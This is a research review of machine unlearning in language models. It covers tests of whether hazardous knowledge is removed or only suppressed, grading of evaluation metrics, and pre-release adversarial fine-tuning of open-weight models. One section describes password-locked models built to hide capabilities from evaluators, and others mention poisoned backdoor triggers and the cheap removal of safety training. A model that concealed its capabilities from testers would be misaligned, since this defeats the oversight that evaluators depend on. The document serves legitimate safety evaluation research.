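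In tests on small models meant to forget either Korean or multiplication and division, students trained to copy the suppressed models relearned the forgotten ability much more slowly than those models did. This held for each of three unlearning methods, and some students were nearly as slow as models that had never learned the ability. The results depended on how well the suppression had worked. In arithmetic, RMU left the suppressed model with 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to forget. For a method that makes answers as uncertain as possible, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. The RMU student was also less robust to relearning.

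Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

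The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter before the repair. WMDP accuracy then returned more slowly under retraining, but MMLU accuracy was about 5% lower, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this result to too little repair, since they used text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data. They expect developers with more resources to do better, but did not test this.

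If a student really starts from random weights, distilling a teacher whose outputs are well behaved can remove the knowledge, because distillation discards the teacher's weights, where the knowledge might survive. The evidence for removal is still how the student was made and how it compares with a never-trained model, not its low score.

### Slow relearning is weak evidence of removal

The filtering and distillation results both rely on how slowly a model learns the forbidden material. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, showed that this speed can change while a model's knowledge stays the same.

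They used a symmetry in the attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other. These blocks multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves every product unchanged, so the model writes the same text. But the next training step changes the model differently, because the weights it acts on have been rescaled.

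Rosati and colleagues trained the models from *Deep Ignorance* on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, then measured accuracy on those questions and on others held back from training.

| Model | Rescaling factor | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter | none | 58.5% | 45.3% |
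| Strong filter | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

With the right rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it look more resistant than the filtered model, although it had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model that learns the answers in a single step, even though its outputs carry no information about them before training.

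They go too far in concluding that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is merely an artefact of how the weights are scaled. Scores on the training questions reflect what the attacker taught the models. On the held-back questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, but that gap is uncertain, with three runs each and a spread of several points. Their attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. They do establish that slow relearning doesn't prove removal, and that a tester should try rescaled versions of a model before crediting it with resistance.

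The same problem affects the bilingual model that Lee and colleagues trained to imitate an English-only one. Its head start may have come from Korean still encoded in its starting weights, or those weights may just have been easier to train. The head start appeared at every learning rate, which makes a simple difference in step size less likely but doesn't rule out a subtler difference in how easily the weights train.

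### Which recovery results survive

Judging by the filtered models, a model without the knowledge WMDP tests may score about 40%. The RMU, NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr scored 28% to 30%, about ten points below that. The comparison is rough because Zephyr is a different model, and its score without the knowledge may be higher or lower than 40%. Still, pushing accuracy down to 25% probably means that unlearning has disrupted the model's ability to answer, including its use of shortcuts.

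Some of the accuracy that recovery tests restore may therefore come from those shortcuts. A stricter measure of recovered knowledge is

(accuracy after the test − 39.9) / (64.4 − 39.9),

where 64.4% is the original Zephyr's accuracy and 39.9% is that of the strongly filtered model. After fine-tuning on five forget-set samples, this gives 92% for RMU, 71% for DPO and 31% for NPO. Measured from their own low scores, the figures were 94%, 81% and 51%.

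The evidence that RMU suppressed the knowledge remains strong. Training on ten samples of harmless science restored nearly all of the original accuracy, well above what shortcuts gave the filtered models. The evidence for NPO is weaker. Deleting some of its weights raised its accuracy from 29.5% to 40.4%, which is about where a model without the knowledge might score. Łucki and colleagues restored NPO fully with 1,000 retain-set samples, but these were multiple-choice questions, so researchers should run the same training on a filtered model before attributing the whole gain to hidden knowledge.

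Shortcuts can hardly explain the recovered wording of the Harry Potter books, and the rounding experiment included a never-trained model, whose score stayed low. Deeb and Roger's results for pretrained facts also still hold, because their test doesn't depend on how quickly the model recovers the facts.

The optimised prefixes need the control most. RMU's 53.9% accuracy is above the 46% from always choosing the longest option, but within the range that strong models reached without seeing the questions. The WMDP++ elicitation results are open to the same doubt, although SimNPO's 60.1% is higher than any of those shortcut scores. In each case, a tester could use the same procedure to fit a prefix on a model trained without the hazardous text and measure how far its accuracy rises.

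## Grading the measurements on models whose training history is known

Tests often give conflicting results for the same unlearned model, and nobody knows for certain how much knowledge the model still has. Researchers can instead check the tests on models whose training history they control. They train some models with a set of facts and others without it, then see whether a metric (any rule that turns a model's outputs or activations into a score) separates the two groups. If it can't, there is little reason to trust it on an unlearned model.

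### Sixty models with a known history

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built two pools of 30 models each from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion weights. They trained every model in one pool and none in the other on facts from 400 questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors.

The researchers varied the training text to keep a metric from separating the pools by the text's style instead of its facts. In the pool with the knowledge, ten models trained on the original answers, ten on paraphrases and ten on biographies that contained the same facts. In the other pool, ten models trained on nothing about these authors, ten on the same questions with wrong answers and ten on biographies of celebrities.

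They graded each metric's faithfulness by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, had an AUC of 0.79, so in about one pairing in five the model that had never seen the facts scored higher than the one that had. This is probably because much of an answer is predictable from the question. A model that invents a name after "The author's full name is" still matches most of the words. When the researchers compared outputs with a paraphrased answer instead, the AUC rose to 0.89.

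### Stability after quantization and retraining

A metric can separate these pools and still give a low score to an unlearned model that has kept the facts. Dorna and colleagues therefore also tested about 400 unlearned models, made with eight methods, before and after two changes. They stored the weights at 4 bits, which adds no information about the authors, and they retrained the models for one pass through the forget set. If a higher score means more knowledge, the two grades are

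quantization grade = score before / score after,

retraining grade = rise in a never-trained model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score,

with both limited to a maximum of 1. Suppose retraining raises the never-trained model's score by 0.1 and the unlearned model's by 0.2. The retraining grade is 0.5, because the unlearned model gained twice as much from the same data and the metric had presumably missed something it already knew.

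ROUGE got 0.93 for quantization but only 0.48 for retraining. Extraction Strength came out best overall. It measures how much of the correct answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly:

extraction strength = 1 − (length supplied / length of the answer).

If a model needs the first 5 pieces of a 20-piece answer to produce the rest, its Extraction Strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. This metric had an AUC of 0.92, and its combined grade of 0.85 was the highest of the 12 metrics. Exact Memorization, the share of the answer's pieces that the model predicts correctly, came second with 0.80.

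Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, separated the pools best, with an AUC of 0.95, but its retraining grade was 0.43. Membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, did well on faithfulness and badly on stability. Three of the four had an AUC of 0.92 or 0.93 but quantization grades between 0.48 and 0.56.

The combined grade is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if any part is low. A metric that always returned the same number would therefore get a low grade, because it would be useless despite being perfectly stable.

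The AUC is the more secure result, because the training history shows which models have the knowledge. Nobody knows how much knowledge each unlearned model kept, so the retraining grade relies on the assumption that faster relearning reveals hidden knowledge. Rosati and colleagues showed that rescaling a model's weights can change how quickly it learns without changing its knowledge. The researchers also graded each metric only on models that the metric had classed as unlearned, so the metrics were not all graded on the same models.

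Even a good metric can mislead if developers try to push it as low as possible. Dorna and colleagues combined four of their better metrics into a forgetting score, on which a never-trained model got 0.31 and a model unlearned with gradient difference got 0.97. When they ranked eight unlearning methods by forgetting and general ability, gradient difference came first with 0.87, while the same formula gives the never-trained model about 0.47. Once they added membership tests that measured closeness to the never-trained model, gradient difference fell to last.

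### Twenty metrics compared

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues extended these tests to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models in their work on the Unlearning Depth Score. This score is computed by copying an unlearned model's activations into the original model to test whether the facts remain. They again used TOFU and the one-billion-weight Llama model. The table shows some of their results.

| Metric | What it reads | AUC | Quantization | Retraining | Overall |
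|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Outputs | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Truth Ratio | Outputs | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Min-K membership test | Outputs | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Extraction Strength | Outputs | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| CKA | Activations | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| Logit lens | Activations | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Activations | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |

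The stability grades are not directly comparable with those in *OpenUnlearning*, because Lee and colleagues changed the formulas. The original ones penalise a score only for rising too much. But quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the original formula gives full marks for that. The new quantization grade penalises changes in both directions:

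1 − |score after − score before| / (score after + score before).

The new formula also penalizes rises less: a score that doubles gets a grade of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 under the original. The Min-K test's quantization grade rose from 0.48 in the earlier study to 0.923. The new formula can't account for all of that increase, so the unlearned models or the scaling of the scores probably differed too.

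Some output-level metrics do well in this comparison. Extraction Strength scored 0.875 overall, not far below the logit lens, although it uses only the model's outputs. Besides the questions, the tester needs the exact answer text and must feed part of it to the model. This is easy for an invented author's biography but much harder for a broad subject such as virology, which has no single correct text.

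CKA, which compares how two models represent the same material, came last even though it reads activations, so looking inside a model is not enough by itself. According to Lee and colleagues, unlearning can rearrange a model's representations without removing knowledge, and even brief retraining rearranges them again. The harmonic mean exaggerates how bad CKA is, because its retraining grade of 0.013 pulls down its overall grade. With ordinary averages its overall grade would be about 0.58, but it would still be last. Another internal metric, based on how sensitive the weights are to the forget set, scored 0.716 and also ranked below Extraction Strength.

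### How far to trust the winner

Lee and colleagues designed both the top-ranked metric, the depth score, and part of the grading, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. They did publish the results for all 20 metrics, and the depth score also had the highest AUC, which does not depend on their new formulas.

The depth score also has a built-in advantage. Its reference is a model never trained on the knowledge, and in the adopted framework, a third of the models without the knowledge were trained on the same data as that reference, so it is unsurprising that they resemble it. Using a reference doesn't guarantee success, though, since CKA also uses one.

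The order of the top measurements is also less certain than AUCs given to three decimal places imply. With 30 models in each pool, an AUC of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.035 by a standard approximation, so the depth score's lead of 0.044 over the logit lens could be partly due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain CKA's low AUC.

Lee and colleagues used the same pools to derive a threshold depth score of 0.77, above which they class a model as erased. When they used other metrics to pick the best configuration of each of the eight methods, only two of the eight exceeded 0.77. One was made with UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy its own predictions with the correct answer made less probable. It had the highest depth score, 0.871, but scored only 0.091 on a combination of membership tests where 1 means indistinguishable from a never-trained model. So two kinds of metric can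 both separate the pools well and still produce opposite results for the same unlearned model.

The depth score changes little after quantization and retraining, but a user who quantizes or retrains the model may still get the facts back. Lee and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that this stability could let developers use the score instead of retesting every model after such changes.

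### Small models and invented authors

For these comparisons, both studies used models with one billion weights and facts that the researchers added by fine-tuning. Such facts may be easier to remove than pretrained ones, and each has one known answer that the model saw in a known form. A metric's grade on TOFU is therefore weak evidence about how well it would detect knowledge that a large model pieced together from thousands of scientific papers.

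Evidence from models that process images as well as text suggests that the rankings do not carry over. In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (October 2026), Chen, He and colleagues applied the same approach to LLaVA-1.5-7B, grading 13 metrics on a benchmark about people's profiles. To build the pools, they combined six sets of training data, three with the correct facts and three without, with five learning rates.

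The word-overlap metrics scored highest here. BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with the correct answer, scored 0.950 overall, and a version of ROUGE scored 0.921. ROUGE's retraining grade was 0.964, compared with 0.48 in *OpenUnlearning*. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank and classification questions barely separated the pools, with AUCs of 0.626 and 0.604, though both measures had excellent stability grades.

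The reference model fine-tuned on the facts got 38.8% of the classification questions right, and the never-trained reference model got 36.7%. On held-out questions about the same people, the never-trained model did better, with 40.4% against 27.4%. Training had apparently taught the model little that these questions measure. A score that hardly changes when a model learns the facts will also hardly change when it relearns them, so the score will look stable for that reason alone.

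Chen and colleagues also combined several metrics into a measure of forgetting. The fine-tuned model scored 0.687 and the never-trained model 0.696, so the measure barely distinguished a model that knew the facts from one that had never learned them. Gradient difference scored 0.781, well above both. A higher score cannot mean that a model is closer to having the facts removed, since the model that never had them was far from the top.

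### Capabilities hidden on purpose

The pools in these studies contain models trained on the facts and models that never saw them, but none deliberately trained to hide them. A metric could separate these two groups perfectly and still fail to detect suppression. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models that hide capabilities. They were concerned that a developer might underestimate a dangerous capability because the developer's tests had failed to elicit it.

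The researchers trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. On programming problems, for instance, a model with seven billion weights behaved like one with a billion unless it received the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

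Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

Training on one category of mathematics problem also restored performance on the others, often even when the researchers had locked each category with a different password. However, training on subjects outside the locked set was not very effective.

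The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model supplied them, the locked model outperformed its teacher but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test.

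The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where a tester can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, they trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this up to 50 times. The training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak one, because the model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

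Locked models make it possible to estimate how often an elicitation technique succeeds when there is something to find. But these estimates are probably too favourable to fine-tuning. The researchers had specifically trained the models to produce the strong behaviour, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. They had also used fine-tuning to add the lock. In a separate experiment with tiny models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

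The locked models follow a simple rule and, unlike models trained with TAR or RepNoise, were not trained to resist recovery. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider them a poor fit for grading prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A prompt might unlock one of these models and still fail against a model trained to resist it.

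## What a benchmark would need before crediting removal

A low score on an ordinary benchmark supports a claim only about the prompts on that test. Before a benchmark can credit removal, it needs tests that a method can't pass just by suppressing answers, and controls that show how a model without the knowledge would perform on each test. Yoon and colleagues call for stricter terminology, which would help readers, but each term still needs a test to show when it applies.

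### Four claims and their tests

A developer who says a model has forgotten something could mean at least four different things. The table lists a test for each.

| Claim about the model | What the tester measures | Controls | Access and computing | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't give the answer under ordinary prompts | Accuracy or leaks on a fixed set of prompts | The original and never-trained models on the same prompts | Prompts only; cheap | Other wordings, and whatever the weights hold |
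| It doesn't give the answer under elicitation | The highest score from paraphrases, worked examples and optimised text | The same techniques on a never-trained model and on one known to hide the knowledge | Prompts for most techniques, weights for optimised text; a new search for each model | Prompts that nobody tried |
| The answer isn't readable from its internal states | How well probes, the logit lens or patching recover the answer | The same instruments on a never-trained model and on one known to hide the knowledge | Weights; cheap once the comparison models exist | Facts in the weights that the activations don't carry |
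| It is no easier to retrain than a never-trained model | Accuracy on held-out facts after further training, at many settings | The original and never-trained models after the same training | Weights, or a service that offers fine-tuning; many training runs | Longer or better training, and hazardous facts that a user puts in the prompt |

A model that passes one of these tests can still fail an easier one. Patil and colleagues edited facts in a model so that the logit lens could hardly find them, yet rephrased prompts still recovered more than a quarter of them. A developer who makes the fourth claim should therefore report results from the other three tests as well.

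The elicitation test needs a never-trained model because some techniques can supply the answer themselves. Soft-token attacks, for example, adjust the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model instead of choosing words. According to *SoK*, they can make a model produce almost any text, including facts it never learned. Feng and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much information a prefix of ordinary tokens could carry, but measuring how much a technique actually adds requires running it on a never-trained model.

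Claims to have removed the effects of particular training data need a further test, since the data can change a model's behaviour well beyond the questions that the data directly answers. Yoon and colleagues suggest using poisoned data, written to make a model misbehave under hidden conditions, such as when a trigger phrase appears. The tester knows what behaviour the data taught, so can easily check whether it remains after unlearning. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to remove it.

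### A score for what retraining recovers

The fourth claim compares three models, and a single number can summarise the comparison:

score = (U − N) / (O − N).

U, N and O are the accuracies of the unlearned, never-trained and original models after the same retraining. A score of 0 means the unlearned model does no better than one that never had the knowledge, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the original. This score is an illustration, not a published metric.

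Suppose the original model reaches 65% after retraining and the never-trained model reaches 35%. An unlearned model that reaches 62% scores 27/30 = 0.90, so it has kept 90% of the original's advantage over the never-trained model. One that reaches 37% scores 2/30, or about 0.07. Its accuracy is 12 points above guessing, but the never-trained model is also 10 points above guessing because of shortcuts in the questions and the retraining itself.

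The same formula works for other changes to the weights. In Zhang and colleagues' rounding experiment, the three models scored 75.6, 13.6 and 85.3 at 4 bits on continuing text from the Harry Potter books. That gives (75.6 − 13.6)/(85.3 − 13.6), or about 0.86, for a model that had seemed completely successful at full precision.

All three models must go through the retraining. The previous recovery figures of 92% for RMU, 71% for DPO and 31% for NPO were adjusted for shortcuts using a filtered model's accuracy before any retraining. If the same training samples would also have improved the filtered model, those figures are too high.

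The tester should also search equally hard for good training settings for each model. In Rosati and colleagues' results on held-back questions, the unfiltered model reached 60.0% and the filtered model 45.3%, but rescaling the filtered model's weights raised it to 54.0%. An unlearned model at 57% would score 0.80 against the first filtered result and 0.50 against the second.

A benchmark needs many questions to detect small differences. With 500 held-out questions, a simple calculation puts the standard error of the 0.07 score at about 0.10, before counting any variation between training runs. The result is compatible with no retained knowledge, but also with about a quarter of the original's advantage. A benchmark should therefore fix a limit in advance and credit removal only if the whole margin of error falls below it.

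The score is also useless if the original and never-trained models perform almost equally on the questions. On the classification questions in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, they differed by only 2.1 percentage points, so one more point of accuracy would move the score by almost half.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

The target score is 0, and a clearly negative score suggests that the method has damaged the model or is still suppressing answers. If the unlearned model in the example guessed at every question even after retraining, it would reach 25% and score (25 − 35)/30, or about −0.33. A leaderboard that treated lower scores as better would rank this model first.

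The benchmark should therefore report accuracy on neighbouring subjects beside the score, using questions like the boundary questions in WMDP++. Yoon and colleagues argue that the right comparison is again the never-trained model. Suppose an unlearned model gets 26% on ordinary virology. If the never-trained model gets 50%, the method has lowered accuracy by 24 points more than removal required. If the never-trained model gets only 30%, most of the loss comes from removing the material, and an unlearned model that still scored 50% might have kept some of that material.

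Testers should measure neighbouring knowledge before and after retraining, because retraining can repair general damage. They could also teach all three models new, harmless facts with the same procedure. If the unlearned model learns these unusually slowly, its low recovery score may reflect slow learning in general. This control would help expose defences that only slow training, but it would miss one that slows training only on the hazardous subject.

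### Working without a never-trained model

Few developers of large models have a second version trained without the hazardous data. Yoon and colleagues suggest three substitutes: a model made by rerunning only the training stage that included the data, this time without it; a smaller model trained from scratch without the data; or the best checkpoint saved before the data was introduced. The first is practical when the developer added the data by fine-tuning. The others differ from the unlearned model in size or in how much general training they have had, so a tester has to consider whether the difference raises or lowers the score.

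If the substitute does worse than a real never-trained model would, the score is too high, and the unlearned model appears to have kept more than it did. If the substitute does better, perhaps because its training data included some hazardous text, the score is too low. The second error is more serious because it can lead the benchmark to credit removal that did not happen.

A cautious tester can set N to the level of guessing. In the example, this raises the score of the model at 37% from 0.07 to 12/40 = 0.30, but that of the model at 62% only from 0.90 to about 0.93. So a missing comparison model matters much more when a method seems to have worked than when it has plainly failed. With N at guessing, a low score is a sound pass on this test, but a middling score could mean either partial removal or good use of shortcuts.

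The tester can also rely less on the comparison by using independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did, but this works much better for dates than for a subject such as virology, where the facts are connected.

For research on methods, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and filtered models are already a suitable pair. A benchmark could have every developer apply a method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. This would show whether the method can remove the filtered-out knowledge from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. It would not certify a much larger model treated with the same method.

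### When suppression is enough

Some researchers think suppression is enough for many products. *SoK* argues this for commercial use, saying developers may even prefer suppression if it meets their practical requirements, though removal should remain a research goal. Yoon and colleagues also accept suppression for such products. On this view, the problem with WMDP scores is mostly labelling. A company should say that its model does not disclose the material under certain tests, instead of saying that the knowledge is gone.

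The case is strongest for a hosted model, which users can reach only through the company's service. The company can filter prompts and answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. If someone finds a prompt that works, the company can change the service the same day. For these reasons, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that hosted models can have higher risk thresholds, provided the company governs itself effectively.

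Removal can also make answers worse. Yoon and colleagues note that a model without the relevant facts may invent plausible but false ones, so a company might want to train refusals even after successful removal.

Other researchers want a stricter standard because access can change. Customers of a hosted model may be able to fine-tune it, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning service. A company can also publish the weights later. A label for suppression should therefore state the conditions it covers and expire when they change. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release.

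Once anyone can download the weights, suppression offers little protection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do this themselves. The developer can't recall the weights or correct its mistake.

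In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) consider suppression a sufficient defence for copyrighted text but require "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a retrained model, for hazardous knowledge. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting.

This rule is too strict for hosted models. Shankar and colleagues themselves say that suppression is enough against casual users who can only send prompts, though not against determined users who search systematically for a way through. The protection a hazardous fact needs therefore depends on what an attacker can change. For a hosted model without fine-tuning, strong results under elicitation, combined with monitoring, can be a reasonable standard. If the company offers fine-tuning, testers should retrain the model through that service, with its filters in place,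 as a customer would. If the weights are public and the developer cites unlearning as a reason the model is safe, the model should have to pass the retraining test.

Some purposes require removal even if no user can extract anything. *SoK* notes that data protection law may demand strong guarantees that a company has deleted someone's data. The case of the stolen mathematical solutions is similar, because filtering the model's outputs doesn't remove the benefit gained from the solutions.

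### Costs, access and gaming

Training the model that never sees the target material takes by far the most compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on about 550 billion tokens, while their longest retraining runs used about 300 million, or roughly 0.05% as many. Sixty such runs, enough to test twenty settings on each of three models, would use about 3% of the tokens needed to train one model from scratch. Researchers could avoid repeating the from-scratch training by sharing one published pair of models.

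This makes it hard to justify skipping the retraining test altogether. A developer who can't afford a never-trained model can still retrain the unlearned and original models, set N to the score expected from guessing, and report the result as an upper estimate.

Outside researchers can usually run only the first two tests in the table on a closed model, because the company keeps the weights and activations private. Tse and colleagues say that audits of models intended for open release need full access to both. For a model that stays closed, the company could let independent testers run retraining on the company's machines, so the weights never leave. Without such an arrangement, outsiders can check claims about disclosure but can't verify claims of removal.

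Developers will also tune their methods to any test that a benchmark adopts. Some have already trained models to defeat the logit lens or to resist a few steps of fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when other researchers attacked the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods, they held for only several hundred steps, so a benchmark with a published, fixed limit of 100 steps would have passed them.

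A benchmark can make this kind of tuning harder by publishing the subject and the rules but keeping the questions and training settings private. It could also wait until a developer has submitted a model before dividing the facts into retraining and test sets, so nobody can protect the test facts separately. Independent attackers should then have time to adapt their attacks to the method. A defence could still happen to beat every attack in use, so the benchmark should date its results and repeat the test when better attacks appear.

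Test questions also become unreliable when developers train on them. When OpenAI tried to make one of its models as capable as possible in biology, its training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. That made sense for the purpose, but WMDP could no longer give a fair score for the resulting model.

### Release decisions that used retraining

Developers mostly don't retrain a model before deciding whether to release it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (2026) describes the dominant procedure as automated benchmarks, expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and trials of how much a model helps people with a task. OpenAI went further in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that refusal rates describe only the released version of a model,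 which a determined attacker would change.

The researchers therefore attacked a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training data and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained it further on biology with a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges.

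An output score would have been misleading on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it refused them all, but after the biology training it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The researchers attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability.

The retrained model, however, still scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level, on most of the biology tests. It generally did somewhat better than other open-weight models. Training for hacking made little difference, and no tested model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level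 in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's test measured danger, so it compared the result with a danger threshold and with models people could already use, rather than with a never-trained model. If an attacker can make a model dangerous, it hardly matters whether the attacker's training restored old knowledge or taught something new. By this standard, a developer can reasonably release a weak model even if nothing has been removed from it, but should hold back a model that passed a removal test if it is easy to make dangerous again.

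The experiment has limits. OpenAI was testing its own product, and its researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and that they may not have reached the model's full potential. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They retrained only gpt-oss, not the open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, which somewhat strengthens the finding that it added little risk.

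Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had a published test of this kind before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers still find it hard to evaluate reliably how well safeguards withstand attack.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. The *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* model card rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, based on benchmarks and tests of the obstacles that real attackers face. Meta inferred the same rating for hacking because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had that rating. The card describes no test of a retrained version, though it refers to a separate report for its methods.

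Muse Glimmer got 86.5% of WMDP's biology questions right, according to Unsloth's repost of the card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The model therefore has much of the knowledge these questions test, so suppression is not the main concern with Meta's biology results. Meta argues that models of similar size have about as much of this knowledge and that larger open-weight models have more. The inference about hacking is weaker, because a model's general ability doesn't show how far specialised training could improve it.

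A Chinese company's release the same month shows that such training can matter. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company called the model so capable at this that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened controls. Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the policy organisation Concordia AI, knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

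Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders time to prepare and outside partners a chance to find problems, which a benchmark score could not provide. But protection that depends on controlled access ends when the weights become public.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, calls for developers to require tests of dangerous capability under adversarial fine-tuning before any open-weight release. It presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, but does not report that anyone retrained the model during those two weeks.
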